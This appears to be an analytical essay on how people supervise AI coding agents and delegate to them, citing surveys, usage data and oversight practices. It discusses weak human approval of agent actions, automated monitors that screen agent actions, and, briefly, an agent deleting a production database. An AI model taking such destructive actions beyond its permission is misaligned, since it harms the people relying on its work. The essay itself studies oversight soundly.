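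A controlled study suggests that some knowledge of computing still helps. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), whose title gives its main result, used a tool that hid the code from all participants. They saw a chat box and a preview of the app, and tried to reproduce a sample application within a time limit.

Nobody there could see any code, so being able to read it can't explain the advantage. People who have studied computing may be better at breaking an app into parts or describing a fault, or they may just be stronger students in general.

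### Supervising by results

Success rates don't show how people supervised the agent. The available studies suggest that people who can't read code mostly check the agent's work by running the program and seeing whether it does what they wanted.

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Of the 181 participants in its online survey, 162 passed the quality checks, 54 in each of three groups. Non-developers had no formal programming training or professional experience, novices had done some courses or small projects, and professionals had worked with code as part of a job or research.

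All three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-generated code, but they checked it differently. Non-developers were the only group to report never checking the code before using it, while about 45% of professionals said they always checked it. Less experienced people relied more on prompting again than on debugging by hand, and found the code harder to understand when something broke. Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap", because people know about the risks but differ in their ability to address them.

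The 45% comes from only 54 professionals, so the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 58%. Participants also used a range of AI tools, including chatbots, so the results don't describe coding agents alone.

The study counts people as vibe coding if they judge the output mainly by running it and fix problems by prompting again, regardless of who wrote the individual lines. Anyone who fits that definition supervises by results to some extent, so the survey is better evidence of how the groups differ than of how common this kind of supervision is.

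Interview evidence on non-programmers alone is scarce. The closest study, *Good Vibrations?* (2025), covers both experts and non-developers. *Good Vibrations?* analysed more than 190,000 words from semi-structured interviews, Reddit threads and LinkedIn posts, and concluded that trust determines whether people delegate to the AI, create with it, or work somewhere in between. Debugging and reviewing code were among the recurring difficulties. Because the study combines the groups, it can't show whether non-programmers find these tasks harder than experts do.

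In an analysis of livestreamed vibe coding cited by Huang and colleagues, non-professionals who could judge the code only by its results struggled to debug it, and one pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat. That person took part in every round, so the Economic Index would probably classify the exchange as a feedback loop, even though they contributed no judgement of their own.

A more successful example is *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), in which a non-programmer describes building an app to manage school trips. She wrote a specification, had Google AI Studio build the app, tested it and got the bugs fixed. She concludes that the tool still makes significant mistakes but can give non-programmers the apps they need without expert help. She was not a typical beginner, since she had already taken an AI course and made more than 20 other things with Google's tools,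 and one success doesn't show how often similar projects fail.

People who can program often supervise by results as well. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted scientists' written accounts of how they check AI-generated code:

| Check | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Run the code | 52.8% |
| Inspect the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspect a plot or other visual output | 16.2% |
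| Compare with a known result | 7.5% |

Some of these scientists may have read the code without mentioning it, but running it was the first check that came to mind. Unlike many non-programmers, a scientist who gets a strange result can usually then read the code.

### What results don't reveal

Checking results works best when the user knows what the right answer looks like. A teacher with a school-trips app can tell that a class of 28 with two pupils absent needs 26 seats on the coach. An accountant can compare a script's totals with last month's books. Users who know the subject may catch mistakes that a programmer would miss.

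It doesn't help much with security. Suppose the teacher's app shows each parent only their own child's medical notes, but the server sends any child's notes to anyone who changes a number in the web address. Every screen looks right, and the teacher would have to think like an attacker to find the fault. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) notes that users often don't ask for the kind of server check that would prevent this. It adds that people without security expertise are poorly placed to spot flaws or keep an app secure after release, and that vibe-coded apps are often built in short bursts with little time for review.

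Automated tests aren't an easy substitute, partly because the same AI often writes them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, can also suit non-technical users poorly. A non-programmer may not be able to tell whether a passing test checked anything important.

The results also don't show what the agent did along the way. Permission prompts are meant to catch harmful actions, but they often ask the user to judge a shell command, which is code. Someone who can't read it can do little except trust the agent or refuse blindly. A sandbox or an automatic check probably protects these users better than another prompt.

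### Safety-critical work

In Wu and colleagues' study, developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did. These developers made up 65 of the 203 respondents.

Wu and colleagues don't give percentages for this comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown. They also don't report adjusting it for how much people used agents, as they did when analyzing awareness of security incidents. The six results aren't independent either, since a small number of developers who are lax about most types of action could produce most of the pattern.

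The group may also be broader than it sounds. "Operational harm" could include a warehouse that stops for an afternoon, and developers of medical devices or aircraft controls probably don't make up nearly a third of the sample. Developers of such systems may also use agents only for internal tools or documentation, where quick approval is less dangerous.

Developers in this group may simply see more permission requests. Suppose two developers each have the patience to read 20 requests a day. One gets 20 and reads them all. The other works under stricter rules, gets 60, and approves 40 without a close look. She reports approving requests less carefully, although she reads as many as the first developer and her employer was trying to be more cautious.

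Some developers of safety-critical software may worry less about each step an agent takes because the software often goes through extensive testing and formal review before release. That would be sensible for code but not for every action, because a later review can't stop an agent from running a command that deletes a database.

Developers may also fail to adjust their trust to the stakes. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers and observed them doing security-related tasks with AI assistants. The engineers trusted the AI about as much with security-critical code as with boilerplate, the standard code that developers reuse across projects. This could explain why safety-critical work doesn't get extra scrutiny, but not why it would get less.

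The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities. Logs that recorded how many requests each developer received, how long she looked at them and what the affected system does would provide a much better test.

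## What coding shows about delegation to AI in other work

Nearly all the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, but Anthropic thinks it may have wider relevance. In its June study, Anthropic writes that what happens on Claude Code "may be a preview of where knowledge work is headed". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Developers adopted agents before people in most other occupations.
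2. Developers gave agents more autonomy as they gained experience with them.
3. Agents are now spreading to other kinds of work.
4. The conditions that let developers give agents more autonomy also exist in that other work.

Therefore, people in other work will also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience.

The argument that other fields will follow coding has to show that people in those fields will find it practical to let agents work unsupervised. Agents could spread to every law firm without that happening.

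### Developers came first

In its February study, Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on its API. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. Coding tasks take many steps, so counting tool calls overstates coding's share of all tasks.

Data on individual workers are clearer. Johnston and colleagues measured the share of text people generated with OpenAI's products that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. In June 2026 the share was 26.8% for the average engineer at client organisations and 1.9% for the average person in a legal job.

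Developers were the first to adopt agents partly because companies built the early ones for them. Codex, for example, started as a programming tool. Johnston and colleagues cite research on Perplexity's web-browsing agent, a more general tool that people used from early on for shopping, travel and learning as well as work. Developers may therefore not be the first to adopt other kinds of agent.

Experience may have led developers to give agents more autonomy, but this is less certain. Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often, but they may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic's staff describe delegating more over time, but among Claude users in general, long-standing users were less likely than others to hand over a whole task with one instruction.

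### New users and new kinds of work

Claude Code is spreading beyond programming. Writing and data analysis doubled from about 10% to 20% of its sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Anthropic. The fastest-growing occupational groups outside software were management, sales and legal. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports even faster growth on Codex:

| Codex use at client organisations | Engineering | Legal |
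|---|---|---|
| Growth in weekly users since February 2026 | 5× | 108× |
| Codex share of tokens, average user | 26.8% | 1.9% |
| Codex share of all tokens the group generates | 88.3% | 17.6% |

The last two rows come from Johnston and colleagues and cover only organisations with good data on job titles.

The 108-fold growth looks large because so few lawyers used Codex before. If 10,000 engineers and ten lawyers had used it in February, 50,000 engineers and 1,080 lawyers would be using it now. The gap between 1.9% and 17.6% suggests that a few people do most of the work with agents. For example, suppose 98 of 100 lawyers use only ChatGPT, while the other two each generate 11 times as much text as a colleague, 95% of it in Codex. Codex's share is then 1.9% for the average lawyer but about 17% for the whole group.

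Habits can change quickly when an employer wants them to. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within a month about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and its staff have no usage limits. Johnston and colleagues point out that use differs between places where the same model is available, so adoption must depend on more than what the model can do.

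New users of coding agents don't always use them for new kinds of work. Engineering operations were the most common use of Codex in many job groups, although sales, marketing and recruiting staff also used it to produce documents. A recruiter who has an agent build a tool for sorting applications, for example, is still delegating programming. These figures don't measure how closely people supervised the agent.

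### Five hours and 42 minutes

Anthropic claims that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It bases this on the growth in the longest Claude Code turns and on its own staff getting better results with fewer interventions. If this is true, other professions might catch up with developers as soon as they trust agents enough.

Anthropic also compares its data with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. That is about a seventh of METR's figure, but it doesn't mean people were using a seventh of the autonomy the model could handle, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working.

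But the two figures measure different things. METR estimates how long each of its test tasks takes a skilled person, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes, and METR would still count it as five hours. Anthropic's figure is the time that passed while the agent was working.

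To convert one into the other, we would need to know how fast the agent works compared with a person:

human working time = turn duration × relative speed

Subtracting 42 minutes from five hours doesn't show how far a 42-minute turn falls short of the horizon, because the amount of human work done in that turn depends on the agent's speed. An agent as fast as a person would do 42 minutes of human work. At seven times that speed, it would do about five hours, which matches the horizon, and at 20 times, it would do 14 hours, well beyond it. The real ratio varies from task to task, and the agent may spend part of a long turn waiting for a test to finish.

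METR's tasks also differ from actual work in that they have no real consequences and the model has nobody to ask. A 50% success rate is too low for most work that people want to leave unattended. A developer also can't give her agent five hours of work if the job takes ten minutes, however much she trusts it.

Anthropic says its figures and METR's aren't directly comparable, and that it included METR's to explain why its own are so much lower. It still concludes that the two sets together suggest people give models less autonomy than the models can handle.

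METR's estimates have grown since then. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, although a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A chart by Globaia, based on METR's data up to April 2026, shows the time horizon doubling every 129 days since 2023.

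The longest turns have not grown nearly as much, but the overhang hasn't necessarily tripled, because faster agents may be doing larger tasks in the same time.

OpenAI's estimates of task size compare better with METR's horizon because both use human working time. In May 2026, about a quarter of individual Codex users made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours, which is half of METR's latest horizon of 16 hours. The other three-quarters made no request that large all month, but they may have had no larger task to give. METR's 16-hour estimate is also for a Claude model, not the models in Codex, and OpenAI's estimates cover what people requested, whether or not the agent completed it.

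Results from OpenAI's researchers suggest that the overhang may be smaller than the horizons imply. Over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved a human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, but probably not all.

The comparison with METR shows only that models can finish some long, well-specified tasks without help, so there is probably room for more autonomy on tasks of that kind. To find out how much, researchers could leave the agent alone on a random half of the tasks in which people normally step in, then compare the results with the other half.

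### Work that is harder to check

Code has some unusual advantages for delegation. A developer can run it, compare two versions line by line, and restore the old version if the new one fails. An agent can also run the tests and fix many of its mistakes before anyone sees them. Other work often lacks these advantages. An agent can't run a test to check whether it has misread a contract, and a lawyer can't take back a letter the other side has already read.

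Whether delegation is worthwhile can depend on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a developer and a lawyer each have a three-hour task, and each expects to redo one in five of the agent's attempts by hand. Each would then spend an average of 36 minutes per task redoing work.

| | Developer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task herself | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Checking the agent's work | 20 minutes | 150 minutes |
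| Average cost of redoing failures | 36 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Average saving from delegating | 124 minutes | −6 minutes |

The lawyer's check takes so long because she has to read the same cases the agent read. The agent is equally reliable in both jobs, but she loses time by using it. She could save time by checking less carefully, which would give the agent more autonomy for a bad reason.

Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. It considers whether other fields will follow software an open question. Johnston and colleagues think software probably came first because the work is digital, splits into separate parts and produces results that people can verify. If they are right, fields whose work lacks these features may not follow.

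Still, some coding mistakes are hard to catch or undo. A security flaw can pass every test, and an agent that deletes a production database may do permanent damage. In other fields, some work is easy to check. An accountant can quickly see whether two totals match, and a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. Delegation will probably spread task by task, starting with tasks that are quick to check, so a single job may include some tasks that people delegate and others they still do themselves.

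Professionals may also doubt that AI can do the work. In the survey for its June 2026 Index, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. People with at least 15 years of experience answered about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgment and an understanding of context. But people in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software, expected the share of tasks AI could do on its own to rise about as much over the next year as people in less exposed occupations did.

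### Autonomy outside coding

On Anthropic's API, humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This pattern may not apply to delegation in other work, because Anthropic's examples are all technical. Its simple task is editing a line of code, and its complex ones are writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and finding unknown security flaws.

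Coding alone could account for the whole drop in human involvement on complex tasks. Suppose software makes up half of the tool calls at each level of complexity. If human involvement in coding fell from 87% on simple tasks to 47% on complex ones, while involvement in other work stayed at 87%, the average on complex tasks would be 67%. Anthropic could check this by publishing separate figures for each field.

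Anthropic's ratings of particular kinds of action say more about other work. For its February study, Claude rated the autonomy and risk of each tool call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions:

| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Send meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watch email and flag urgent business messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
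| Deploy fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieve a patient's medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Move reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Some agents outside coding already work with a lot of autonomy, but their users may not have granted it by gradually relaxing approval settings, as users of coding agents did. A company that wants automatic meeting reminders, for example, will probably build a system that sends them without approval from the start. This is some reason to doubt that other fields will repeat the history of coding.

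Anthropic chose the table's examples because they had unusually high autonomy or risk, so the table is weak evidence that people give agents less autonomy when the stakes are higher. Some of the examples may also be simulations, and Anthropic considers the ratings useful mainly for comparing actions with each other.

Data on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, should be better evidence, but the June Index combines Cowork with ordinary chat in its autonomy scores, so it can't show how much people delegate to Cowork alone. If Cowork users delegate more than chat users, the combined score is too high for chat and too low for Cowork.

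The combined data show that people often stay involved in higher-paid work even as Claude produces more of it. Anthropic divided work conversations into three groups by the typical wage for the task. Compared with the lowest-paid group, conversations in the highest-paid group had 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. However, many of these conversations were in chat, where the user has to reply for the work to continue.

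Claude Code users sometimes delegate writing completely, for example by producing a blog post from a single prompt. So people will delegate at least some non-coding work when they use an agent, although these users may already delegate their code.

Anthropic's staff provide some evidence of how supervision changes in other jobs. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Wilmers and colleagues found that staff were building tools to track what their agents were doing. Non-technical employees had trouble keeping up with their agents' output, a problem developers elsewhere have also reported. This supports the idea that coding is a preview of delegation in other work, but only for a company that sells agents and encourages everyone to use them.

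### How much research Claude leads at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share was below 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports 1% in March.

Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. At the lowest level, AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works with no human involvement, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use. Anthropic placed none of its research at AL5 and more than 90% at AL3 or AL4. If 26% was at AL4, at least 64% was at AL3.

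The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If Claude's abilities in February fell just short of AL4 for a quarter of the work, a small improvement in the spring would have moved all of it to AL4. Each month's average level would show whether the change was gradual.

The estimate also depends on Anthropic's own judgments about records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't read. A high figure is good advertising for Claude and supports the company's warnings about the pace of AI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic released the figures because it thought the public needed more information while the world considers slowing AI development. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

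METR has already done some outside checking. It studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. That is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads only 26% of the work, though METR didn't confirm that figure. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in supporting its conclusions.

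Outsiders have few other sources of evidence on automated AI research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this evidence in *When AI Builds AI* as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. They propose tracking whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up with its pace.

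Even if the 26% estimate is accurate, it is weak evidence about delegation in law or medicine, because AI research involves a great deal of programming and Anthropic's staff know Claude better than almost anyone. It is better evidence of how far delegation can go in favourable conditions.

### Should rules require approval of every action?

In its February study, Anthropic advises against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It wants policymakers to focus instead on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene.

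The main evidence from coding is that experienced users approve fewer actions and interrupt more. But what people choose to do isn't necessarily safe. If experienced factory workers removed the guards from their machines, we wouldn't conclude that the guards were useless. Developers may switch off permission prompts because they are annoying, and may keep them off even after an occasional disaster.

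Later results give stronger evidence that approval by a person can be a very weak safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Wu and colleagues, who don't sell agents, also found that most developers often approve some actions without close review.

The number of actions also makes it hard for people to review them all. Mint reports that in August, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by agents on the company's main internal platform. Checking a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take people about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for more than 17,000 full-time employees.

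Anthropic instead has software screen every action before it happens. The software blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These figures show that automatic screening is possible on a huge scale, but not how many harmful actions it missed.

These are reasons not to make people approve every action, but they apply much less to approving a few important ones. Only 0.8% of the API actions appeared irreversible, so requiring approval for just those would interrupt people far less often. Someone would still have to identify those actions in advance, which is hard with shell commands because they can do almost anything. But most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already wanted agents to consult them before touching critical or production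 code.

Approval may also matter more outside coding. A developer can let an agent run 40 commands and still read the code before releasing it. When an agent pays an invoice or sends a letter to a patient, the action takes effect immediately, so any check has to happen before a person approves it. Anthropic warns that its strongest findings come from Claude Code and may not apply elsewhere, but it doesn't limit its advice on approval rules to coding.

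Anthropic has an obvious interest in that advice. Approval rules would slow its agents down, and it offers auto mode as an alternative.

It is probably right about blanket approval anyway. Its suggestion that monitoring and intervening can replace it is weaker. An interruption rate of 9% shows that users sometimes stop agents, but not that they stop them before something goes wrong. Anthropic could repeat its experiment with testers who watch an agent on auto-approve, and count how many dangerous commands they stop in time.
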